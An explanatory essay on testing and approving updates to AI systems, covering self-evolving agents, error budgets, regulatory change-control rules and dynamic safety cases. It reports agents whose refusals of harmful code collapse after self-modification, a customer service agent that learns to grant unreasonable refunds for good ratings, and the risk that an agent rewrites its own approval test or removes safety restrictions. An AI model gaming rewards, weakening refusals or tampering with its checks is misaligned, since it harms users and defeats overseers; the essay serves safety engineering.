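The tests also have to cover more than what the update is meant to improve. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, found that fine-tuned models often followed instructions as well as before and produced pictures that were at least as good, but their harmful output returned. A company that measured only quality would have called the update a success. The warehouse robot could get better at detecting dark uniforms and worse at detecting kneeling people, so the company has to repeat its old tests as well as running new ones.

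### Agents that change themselves

Some AI agents update themselves by saving lessons from earlier tasks, writing new software tools or rearranging the steps of their work, and some also retrain the model they run on. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such changes make agents less safe when nobody intends harm.

One coding agent worked through three rounds of programming problems and wrote itself notes on strategy. Without the notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to use its notes only as reference material lowered that share to 13.1%. The experiment compared the notes with no notes, so some of the drop in refusals may come from putting a lot of coding advice before a request.

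Another agent rearranged its workflow over 20 rounds to get better at programming. In the final workflow, which looked innocuous, the agent wrote three answers and then combined them or chose among them. Harmful requests now succeeded 83.1% of the time, up from 54.4%. The last step tended to favour the most detailed answer, even when the detail made it more harmful.

A customer service agent changed much more suddenly. Its behaviour was stable for most of the first 60 rounds of a simulation, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning of the change. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings.

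Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.3% of the time. An explicit instruction to assess the project's safety beforehand raised this to 69%.

The models date from 2025, and some sets of scenarios were small and handwritten, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. The underlying problem is likely to last longer, because these agents improved at what their feedback rewarded, and that didn't include safety.

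### Updates that are safe only separately

Two updates can each pass every test and still be dangerous together. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in an agent's harness (the prompts, memory, skills and tools around the model). For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted only pairs for which the first three runs were safe and the agent still did its job.

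In a simulated banking environment, 22 of 157 such pairs (14%) were unsafe together. On a broader benchmark, 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) were. There were also 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe even though every pair within them was safe. In the simplest example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use certain bank accounts, and another adds an account to that list. Together they give Bob access to an account that neither update alone would have given him.

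One update might raise the robot's speed limit because its camera can now detect people further away. Another might save battery power by having the camera take fewer pictures per second. Each update could be safe without the other.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. An agent with ten saved items in each of three components has 300 possible pairs and 1,000 possible sets of three across components, and one new item adds 120 more combinations. Zhang and colleagues therefore check only the combinations that come up while the agent is working, which left failures in at most 1.27% of cases. The warehouse company makes few updates, so it can take the simpler approach of installing them one at a time and testing each with everything already in use.

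### How approvals add up

Even a good test lets some bad updates through. Suppose each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing, and the company tests 20 of them over the years. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A system can also get worse without any test giving a wrong result. No finite test can show that two models are exactly equally good, so testers usually allow a margin. Suppose the robot's camera misses 1% of people, as it did in the darker warehouse, and a new model passes if its miss rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the previous model's. If every monthly update uses the whole margin, the miss rate reaches 2.2% after a year, although every model passed correctly. With a proximity sensor that fails in 0.1% of cases, the chance of a collision within 1,000 encounters is then also about 2.2%, more than twice the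 1% limit.

A smaller margin would slow this down but require much more data. Suppose the old and new models disagree on 0.4% of the test images. The company then needs about 25,000 images of people to show with 95% confidence that the new model is within 0.1 percentage points of the old one, with an 80% chance of success if the two are equally good. Halving the margin would raise that to about 100,000 images.

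It takes less work to compare each new model with both the original and the previous one. The miss rate then can't exceed 1.1% unless a test gives a wrong result. Comparing only with the original would be a mistake, because if retraining had reduced the miss rate to 0.4% by June, a July model that missed 1.1% would still pass.

The company can set an error budget, which limits the chance that any harmful update passes its tests. A budget of 5% split equally across 20 updates allows each harmful update at most a 0.25% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is then at most the sum of these chances, 5%, even if the test results are not independent.

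If nobody knows how many updates there will be, test number k can have an error rate of

αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1))

where δ is the whole budget. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), nearly everything cancels when the rates are added, and the total never exceeds δ. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth only 0.045%.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the previous one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in diagnostic software. Software may be more prone to it because a company can produce a new version far more quickly than a new drug.

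They simulated a program that classifies patients, and measured its sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one improved. The researchers then compared several policies for approving updates. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures taking turns. In another, the proposals improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end:

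| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals get better and worse in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% |
| Test against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Test against all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Testing against the last version failed in the first simulation, and testing against the original did poorly in the second. Only the policy in the last row did well in both. The researchers designed the first simulation to provoke bio-creep, so it shows that the decline can happen but not how often it happens with real products.

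The error budget allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals within any window of 15 rounds. Once a test falls outside the window, its share of the budget can be reused. Without this reuse, the allowance for each new test would shrink until hardly any update could pass. But the guarantee is weaker than that of a lifetime budget. With monthly updates, ten years contain eight windows, so the expected number of bad approvals could reach 1.6.

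The policy also delays good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, its sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole period, compared with 79.0% for approving everything. When conditions kept changing so that different models were best at different times, the policy did much worse than never updating, ending at 63.3% sensitivity compared with 77.3%. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of models is reasonably stable before using the policy. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the harder problem of controlling errors when the data shifts.

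### When an error budget is worth its cost

A Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for learning systems. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and a lifetime error budget.

In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation. When it adopted every change that did well in a quick check, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, none of the 2,000 runs did, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. With an ordinary 5% test for each change, the program also accepted no such changes, and it needed slightly fewer evaluations than with the error budget.

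In a second set of experiments with noisier results, the budget reduced the share of runs with such a mistake from between 3% and 4% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were cases of accepting changes that had no effect, and it also made the program reject more of the useful changes. This affects small improvements most. In one calculation, a modest improvement had a 29% chance of passing an ordinary 5% test, but less than a 5% chance when it was the tenth to draw on the budget.

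A lifetime budget therefore seems worthwhile when a single bad update could seriously injure someone, but less so when the company can easily reverse the damage. Rejecting an update can also be risky. If the staff have changed uniforms, the old camera model may be more dangerous than a new one that narrowly failed its test. The company should test both on current images, and slow the robot down if neither is good enough.

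### Algorithms that can return no solution

The computer scientist Philip Thomas and his colleagues built a safety test into the learning process itself. Wu and colleagues cite their 2015 work on improving a system's decisions with high confidence. Thomas later named a broader class of such methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a function g that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and the algorithm has to satisfy

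Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) the solution the algorithm returns and δ the permitted chance of error. The algorithm typically divides the data into two parts. It uses the first to find a promising solution and the second to calculate a cautious estimate of g. If this estimate is above zero, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

For the robot's camera, g could be the miss rate minus 1%. Suppose the company sets aside 5,000 images of people for the safety test. If the new model misses 35 of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 0.93%, and the model passes. If it misses 40, the bound is about 1.04%, and the company keeps the old model, even though the new model's miss rate in the test was only 0.8%.

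This limit stays fixed however many updates there are, so the miss rate can't keep rising by 0.1 points a month. But each safety test can still be wrong, so a company that runs one every month also needs an error budget. It needs new test images too, because engineers who repeatedly adjust a model to pass the same test will eventually fit it to that test. The guarantee covers only the behaviour that g describes, in situations like those in the test images.

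### Keeping the test out of an agent's reach

An agent that can rewrite its own software could also rewrite the test its updates must pass. Wu and colleagues therefore place the test, its data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that proposed changes can't alter. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) similarly recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness and having someone review the new code before use. Otherwise, an agent might remove a safety restriction because it slows the work.

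The design in *SafeEvolve* (2026) changes one component at a time and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, so that engineers can attribute any difference in results to that change. It also stores what they need to reverse the change. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for similar precautions, including tests on tasks the agent hasn't seen and a trial release to a few users. However, reversing a change can't recover customer data that the agent has already leaked.

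*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines a fixed error budget with an agent that can change only its harness and a small add-on to the model. With the full set of checks and repair steps, one strong model solved four more of 52 programming problems than it did without them, and another solved five more. This suggests that strict approval needn't prevent improvement, but the test was small and measured only programming skill. Wu and colleagues also note that Sengupta does not prove that the whole combination is safe.

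Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that the resources required for verification and evaluation determine how far reliable self-improvement can go. If that is right, an agent that proposes a thousand changes a day won't improve reliably any faster than someone can test them.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and reviewed later changes separately. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers describe in advance the changes they planned and how they would keep the device safe and effective. Feng and colleagues pointed out that the proposal did not specify how to test the updates.

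A US law of 2022 put the idea on a firmer footing. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides the plan into three parts:

| Part | What the manufacturer explains | What the robot's plan might contain |
|---|---|---|
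| Description of modifications | Which changes it intends to make | Monthly retraining on new images from the same warehouse |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | 5,000 fresh images, a miss rate below 1%, and a way to restore the old model |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | The effect of a new camera model combined with a higher speed limit |

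(The robot isn't a medical device, so the last column is only an illustration.) The impact assessment compares the changed device with the original and considers how the changes affect each other. This addresses both bio-creep and updates that are safe individually but not together. But a manufacturer doesn't have to include an error budget, so the FDA's reviewers would have to notice if a plan gave updates too many chances to pass.

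Feng and colleagues also note that a company has an incentive to list as many kinds of changes as the FDA will allow. Some makers of medical products have introduced changes mainly to hinder competitors, extend patents or sell an old product as new. A plan should therefore require evidence of a benefit as well as evidence that the device is no worse.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system must pass before its first release. A change counts as substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn after release are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This exemption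 may not cover a model that learns only when engineers retrain it each month, but such planned retraining probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification anyway.

If the company sold the robot for use in hospitals, that would almost certainly be a substantial modification, because its intended purpose would change. A customer who made such a change could become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

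The EU exemption is sensible, since a full assessment every month would discourage useful updates. But a company that assesses itself could write a plan that allows each model's miss rate to be 0.1 points higher than the last model's. No single update would then be a substantial modification, even after the miss rate had doubled. The company could still be violating the Act's requirements on accuracy and risk management, but no new assessment would reveal it. A plan with a fixed limit on the miss rate would avoid the problem.

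### The one-third criterion

General-purpose models need a different rule, because thousands of companies adapt models that someone else developed. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties are then limited to the modification. If the company can't find out that figure, it uses a third of the Act's general thresholds instead, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

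This threshold is extremely high in light of the research on fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trained a model on two trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and a customer fine-tunes it with five passes through 100 examples of 500 tokens each. For a given model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the customer's 250,000 tokens take about one eight-millionth of the computing power of the original training. This fine-tuning could severely weaken the model's refusals while using less than a two-millionth of the computing power needed to reach the threshold.

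In defence of the criterion, it determines who must produce documentation and similar material, and was never a test of safety. It is easy to apply, and a much lower threshold would impose these duties on many small companies that change very little. But computing power measures how much work went into a change, which is a poor guide to its effect on safety. A company below the threshold should still repeat the original model's safety tests, whether or not the law makes it a provider.

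### When a changed system is still the same system

These rules assume that people can tell whether a system is still the one somebody assessed. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) treats retraining as part of the nature of AI systems, so having the same parts can't be what makes a system the same over time.

Ferrario instead uses three conditions for treating two systems as identical. They must have the same technical function, such as detecting people in images. They must be subject to the same commitments, for example on accuracy, safety and fairness. And they must fulfil those commitments to the same level. Two parcel-sorting machines with different neural networks can therefore count as identical if they meet the same commitments equally well. A chatbot that a company adapts for another country, with new rules on language and fairness,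 is probably a different system because its commitments have changed.

The levels can be broad. In one of Ferrario's examples, any system with an accuracy of at least 90% gets the top level. By that measure, a robot that detects 99% of people and one that detects 97.8% are the same system, although the second misses more than twice as many. If the top level began at 98.5%, they would be different systems. The answer depends on the threshold, so a company can't use the theory to decide where to set it.

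Ferrario's treatment of repairs is also puzzling. He describes a fitness app that a fault makes worse and an overhaul restores to its original level. In his view, the old app has ceased to exist and the repaired one is new. But his formula compares only the levels at two dates, and the levels before the fault and after the repair are equal. He adds that the comparison relies on a continuous path between the two dates, though the formula doesn't state what would break that path.

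For assurance, asking which evidence still applies to the changed system is more useful. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) label the parts of a safety case and express each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula, so that software can highlight the evidence a change has invalidated. They demonstrate this on a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle, a system very similar to the warehouse robot.

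After a monthly retraining, the robot's stopping distance and the sensor's failure rate are unchanged, so the company can keep its evidence for both. It needs new evidence for the camera's miss rate and a new authentication code for the model file. It should also check whether the new model tends to miss people in the situations where the sensor fails. The company doesn't have to decide whether the retrained robot is still the same robot to do these things.

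### Safety cases that change with the system

A dynamic safety case extends this idea to unplanned changes. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term for safety cases that people maintain throughout a system's life. The paper also says that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators, measurements that can show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds.

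*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses such measurements to revise the risk assessment itself, with an autonomously taxiing aircraft as its example. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a similar system for frontier models. The system links claims to live indicators, so that new information about a model or its use can prompt a review of the claims that depend on it.

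For the robot, one indicator could be how often the sensor stops it for a person the camera missed. A miss rate of 1% leads to about ten such stops in a five-day week, and a rate of 2.2% leads to about 22. If the company reviews the camera whenever a week has 17 or more, it will have one or two false alarms a year but will notice the higher rate in nearly nine weeks out of ten. This check would reveal a year of gradual decline even if every monthly test had compared the new model only with the previous one.

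Software can also update a figure for how confident people should be in a claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) presents a method that raises confidence while an indicator shows no violations and lowers it promptly when one occurs. Herd and Heinemann chose this prompt response over exact probability calculations, and tested the method in a simulation of a car that detects construction cones. The resulting figure works better as a warning than as an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

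*ACCESS* (2024), a method for building assurance cases, lets engineers choose which parts of a case to check automatically during operation. The check only reports whether the case still holds, and other parts of the system control whether it returns to a safe state. This division is sensible because a fault in the safety case software can't directly steer the robot.

The main objection to live indicators is that people choose them, so they detect only the kinds of failure somebody foresaw. If dust blocks both the camera and the sensor, for example, no emergency stop occurs, so counting emergency stops doesn't reveal the failure. An indicator can also improve as the system gets worse. The customer service agent that learned to give away refunds did so to get good ratings, and a manager who watched only the ratings might have thought it was doing well.

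Broader indicators help, such as complaints, near misses that staff report, and unexplained changes in cost. The company can also have people examine a random sample of ordinary cases without telling them what to look for. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts do a thorough review every couple of years, with updates approved automatically in between. Two years is far too long for an agent that can change after a single conversation. Someone who read ten of the refund agent's conversations every week would probably have noticed the problem long before any scheduled review.
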